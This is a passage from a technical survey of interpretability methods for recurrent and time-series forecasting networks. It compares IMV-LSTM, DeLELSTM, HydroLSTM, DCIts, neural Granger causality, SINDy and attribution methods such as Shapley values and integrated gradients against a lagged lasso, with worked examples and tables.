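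In one of their experiments, the models forecast fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in Beijing from ten hours of pollution and weather data. The version with fully separate states had a root mean squared error of 24.29, compared with 26.31 for an elastic net on all variables and lags. For indoor temperature, its error was half the elastic net's, at 0.009 against 0.018. In another version, IMV-Full, the gates use all the variables, so information about one variable can still influence another's state.

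The timing is harder to interpret because a hidden state from five hours ago also contains information from earlier hours. A large weight on it therefore does not show that the input from that particular hour mattered.

DeLELSTM, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DeLELSTM*, combines an ordinary LSTM with a second one that has a separate state for each variable. At every time step, it uses least squares to approximate the ordinary hidden state H(t) by the separate states h:

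```
H(t) ≈ Σ_i [ α_i h_i(t−1)  +  β_i ( h_i(t) − h_i(t−1) ) ]
```

The first term represents the information the network already held about variable i, and the second represents what the latest observation added. DeLELSTM makes its forecast from the approximation, so the explanation is part of the calculation. On hourly electricity consumption, its error was 1.72, against 2.03 for IMV-Full. On Beijing pollution, it did no better than an ordinary LSTM, with an error of 26.61 against 26.57.

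Wang and colleagues measure the importance of new information by β/(α + β), using absolute weights. This can mislead when a variable changes slowly. Suppose one entry of h_i rises from 0.80 to 0.81, with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5. By this measure, new information gets 90% of the importance. But the old state contributes 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 to the sum and the change contributes only 4.5 × 0.01 = 0.045, so about 90% of the sum comes from the past. They found that new information had almost 99% of the importance for temperature, dew point, snow and rain after six in the morning. Slow hourly changes in these variables may partly explain that result.

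The approximation can also be too flexible. The electricity data have 16 variables and therefore 32 weights per time step. Wang and colleagues tried hidden states with 32, 64 and 128 entries. With 32 entries, the weights could reproduce almost any hidden state exactly, whatever the variables were.

The two methods rank the variables in the Beijing data differently. IMV-LSTM ranks wind speed, pressure, snow and rain high, while DeLELSTM ranks wind speed, past pollution, dew point and temperature high. Both papers describe their ranking as consistent with research on Beijing's air. The forecasting tasks were not identical, and correlated variables such as pressure and dew point can replace each other, so both rankings may describe their own networks correctly. But if two different rankings both agree with domain knowledge, that agreement is too weak a test.

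HydroLSTM, introduced by De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues (2024) in *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems*, makes lags easier to interpret by giving the gates a window of past inputs, with a separate weight for each lag. The gates of an ordinary LSTM receive only the current input and the previous hidden state. In ten catchments, HydroLSTM needed fewer cell states than a standard LSTM to reach similar accuracy. Across 588 American catchments, the lag weights showed patterns typical of rivers fed by snowmelt, recent rain or older rain. The weights describe only the gates, and the cell state can also carry the effects of inputs from before the window.

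A lag's effect may also change from day to day. *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (Barić and Horvatić, 2026) presents DCIts, a convolutional network with no recurrent state. For each forecast, it calculates a positive or negative coefficient for every variable and lag, multiplies the coefficients by the inputs and adds up the results. To find how many lags matter, Barić and Horvatić start with a long window and train the network several times. They keep the coefficients whose average is more than 1.95 times their standard deviation across runs, and take the longest lag at which a substantial number remain.

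The coefficients of DCIts depend on the inputs, so they are not exactly the effects of changing an input. For example, if the coefficient on an input x equals x, that input contributes x² to the forecast, and a small increase in x changes the forecast by about 2x times that increase.

These networks are good options when the analyst has not yet trained a model and wants to know how the inputs contribute to forecasts. They cannot explain an existing LSTM, because a newly trained network has different internal signals.

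### Selecting variables or lags during training

Neural Granger causality, which Alex Tank and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies a group lasso penalty to a network's input weights. In the LSTM version, each input variable has four weights per unit, one for each of the three gates and one for the input node, which makes 12 weights in a three-unit network. The penalty treats these 12 weights as a group and, after each training step, reduces the group's length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, a length of 0.05 shrinks to 0.04, and a length of 0.008 becomes exactly zero. Once all 12 weights stay at zero, the variable can no longer affect the forecast.

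Tank and colleagues tested the method on simulations such as Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere in which each variable depends on itself and three neighbours. With long enough series, the method recovered most of these links. The LSTM version selects variables but not lags, because the recurrent state can carry an input forward for any number of steps. A feedforward version has separate weights for each lag, so it can select both.

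This method works better than a lagged lasso when many candidate inputs have nonlinear effects and the analyst wants to know which ones improve the forecast. It would have nothing to select in a network that receives only the 10-year yield. If the analyst added the other market variables as inputs, the selection would describe the new network, not the original. The method can also select one closely related input in place of another, as an ordinary lasso can.

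Another approach makes a network's internal signals easier for a lasso to describe. Kabus, Hackenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding interpretable ℓ1-regression into neural networks for uncovering temporal structure*, applied it to videos of mouse brain activity. Their network, an autoencoder, compresses each video frame into a smaller set of numbers. A lasso predicts these numbers from their values in the previous five frames, and the network has to reconstruct the current frame from the prediction.

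Training the network is difficult because it must account for how the lasso's weights would change if the compressed numbers changed. Kabus and colleagues used least angle regression for this because its weights change linearly between the points where a variable enters or leaves the regression. They compared three ways of training at three penalties. The prediction error is relative to the size of the signal.

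| Training | Prediction error, penalty 0.005 | Prediction error, penalty 0.02 | Reconstruction error (×10⁻³), penalty 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network first, lasso afterwards | 0.472 | 0.853 | 0.087 |
| Lasso inside, network not adjusted through it | 0.421 | 0.791 | 0.101 |
| Network and lasso trained jointly | 0.398 | 0.699 | 0.103 |

Training the lasso jointly reduced the prediction error by 16% at the weaker penalty but increased the reconstruction error by 18%. The weights differed between recordings of the mouse exploring a familiar virtual environment and recordings of it exploring a new one. They did not differ significantly between recordings from the same environment.

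The study's network was not recurrent, and its lasso used the network's own past signals instead of outside variables. The study is still relevant to LSTM-LagLasso, which also fits the lasso after training the network. Ordinary training does not favor signals that a few lagged terms can describe. Training the network and the lasso together could help an analyst who wants short equations and can accept some loss of accuracy.

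### Finding an equation for the state

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a method for finding an equation that describes how a system changes from one time step to the next. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published it in 2016. For an internal signal, the analyst calculates a library of candidate terms from the previous state h and the current input x, such as h, x, h² and hx. A sparse regression then selects a few of them to predict the next state. The usual algorithm fits all the terms, deletes those with small weights, and refits the rest, repeating until the list stops changing.

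In 2024, Daniel Weinhardt, Maria Eckstein and Sebastian Musslick applied SINDy to recurrent networks trained on people's choices between options with uncertain rewards. They wanted to turn each network into a short learning rule that psychologists could read.

A simple case shows what such a rule might look like. Suppose a network tracks the value Q of an option and receives r = 1 after a reward and r = 0 otherwise. It moves Q 30% of the way towards 1 after a reward and 10% of the way towards 0 after no reward. One equation covers both cases:

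```
Q(t) = 0.9 Q(t−1) + 0.3 r(t) − 0.2 r(t) Q(t−1)
```

SINDy can find this rule with three terms. The analyst should leave r² out of the library because it equals r when r is always 0 or 1. The rule is harder to recover with a lagged regression on past rewards, since the product term makes the effect of each old reward depend on all the later ones. A changing forget gate in an LSTM causes the same problem.

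SINDy also handles long memory well because including the previous state removes the need for a long lag window. It is the better choice for studying how a unit updates its state.

SINDy's fit can look better than it is. In a one-unit network that keeps 98% of its state each day and receives white noise, the previous state alone explains 96% of the next one, so an equation with no input would seem nearly perfect. Small errors in the weights also accumulate. If SINDy estimates 0.97 instead of 0.98, the equation loses half of its state in 23 days instead of 34. The analyst should therefore start the equation from a known state, run it for many days using only the inputs, and compare the result with the network's signal.

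The number of candidate terms grows quickly with the size of the network. A three-unit LSTM with one input has seven variables: the input and two states for each unit. A library of terms built from these variables has 36 terms if it stops at squares and products of two variables, and 120 if it also includes cubic terms. With 100 units, the quadratic library has 20,503 terms.

### Dividing a signal among the network's inputs

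Attribution methods divide one value of a signal or forecast among the inputs that produced it. They work on an existing network and can give a different result for each day. They cover only the network's own inputs, so they can show which past yields mattered to the bond network but not whether its signals move with gold.

**Shapley values**, an idea from game theory, measure how much an input changes the result when the analyst adds it to a set of other inputs. They average this over all possible sets S of the other inputs:

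```
φ_k = Σ_S  |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]
```

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the signal when the network receives the real values of the inputs in S and replacement values for the rest.

Nunes rejected Shapley values in the 2022 thesis because the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of features. This is true in general but hardly matters for the network Nunes analysed. If its state resets before each six-day sequence, it has six input values, which form 64 subsets. The same 64 runs can be used for every hidden and cell state, so the whole sample would need about 306,000 runs of a very small network. With 21 days of input there are 2.1 million subsets per sequence, but grouping the days into seven blocks of three reduces this to 128.

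The choice of replacement values is a bigger problem. If yields are near 0.5% and the analyst replaces one day with the long-run average of 3.1%, the input jumps by 2.6 percentage points and back, which never happened in training. The network's response may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Taking whole sequences from other dates as replacements does not fully solve this, because mixing them with the real values still creates jumps.

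**Integrated gradients** move the inputs gradually from a baseline, such as a constant average yield, to their real values. Each input's attribution is the signal's average sensitivity to that input along the way, multiplied by the input's change from the baseline. The attributions add up to the signal's total change. Perhaps 50 steps are enough, however many inputs there are.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** works backwards through the network and divides each unit's value among the quantities that produced it. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and there is no obvious way to divide the product's value between the signal and the gate. Arras and colleagues assign all of it to the signal.

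Two small examples show how the methods differ. In both, a unit has two inputs, each equal to 1 with a baseline of 0. In the first example, the unit outputs the sum of the inputs, capped at 1. In the second, one input is a signal and the other is a gate that multiplies it.

| Method | Sum with a limit of 1 | Signal times gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the real input, times the input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
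| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The plain gradient misses both inputs in the first example because the output has reached its limit. In the second example, relevance propagation assigns the gate no relevance, although closing it would reduce the output to zero. If a unit becomes inactive at low yields, this rule could miss the inputs that made it inactive.

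In 2020, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues tested common attribution methods on artificial time series in which they knew the important variables and times. The methods failed to identify these reliably in several kinds of network, including LSTMs, largely because their scores mixed the importance of a time step with that of a variable. Scoring the time steps first and then the variables within each step improved the results considerably. This mixing cannot occur in a network with only one input variable.

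In 2025, Hyeongwon Jang, Changhun Kim and Eunho Yang found a problem with how attribution methods are tested. A common test removes the inputs with the largest attributions and measures how much the output changes. If one input raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both changes nothing, so a method that correctly found both scores poorly. With measures that avoid this cancellation, ordinary integrated gradients did better than several newer methods.

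Attributions for single days also have to be summarised. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that general conclusions require many representative cases. They cite a 2022 study by Jiang and colleagues, who analysed an LSTM's gradients during floods and found three typical patterns, one dominated by snowmelt, one by recent rain and one by older rain. HydroLSTM's lag weights later showed the same three patterns.

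Attribution is better than a lagged lasso when the analyst wants to know which past inputs affected a particular signal or forecast. For a small network, exact Shapley values are feasible to compute, and the analyst can check them by changing the inputs directly.

The table compares these methods with a lagged lasso.

| Method | What it explains | Must the network change? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
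| Lagged lasso on outside variables | Which variables and lags move with a signal | No | The network may not use them |
| Probe | Whether the state contains information about a variable | No | The information may come straight from the inputs |
| IMV-LSTM, DeLELSTM | How each input variable contributes to forecasts | Yes | Rankings differ between methods |
| HydroLSTM | Which lagged inputs control the gates | Yes | Leaves out older inputs held in the cell state |
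| DCIts | The coefficient of each variable and lag in each forecast | Yes | Has no recurrent state to explain |
| Neural Granger causality | Which input variables a forecast needs | Yes | The LSTM version does not select lags |
| Jointly trained lasso | How internal signals depend on their own past | Yes | Less accurate reconstruction |
| SINDy | How the state changes at each step | No | Small errors accumulate, and large networks need huge libraries |
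| Shapley values, integrated gradients, relevance propagation | Which inputs produced a particular value | No | Results depend on the baseline or the rule for gates |
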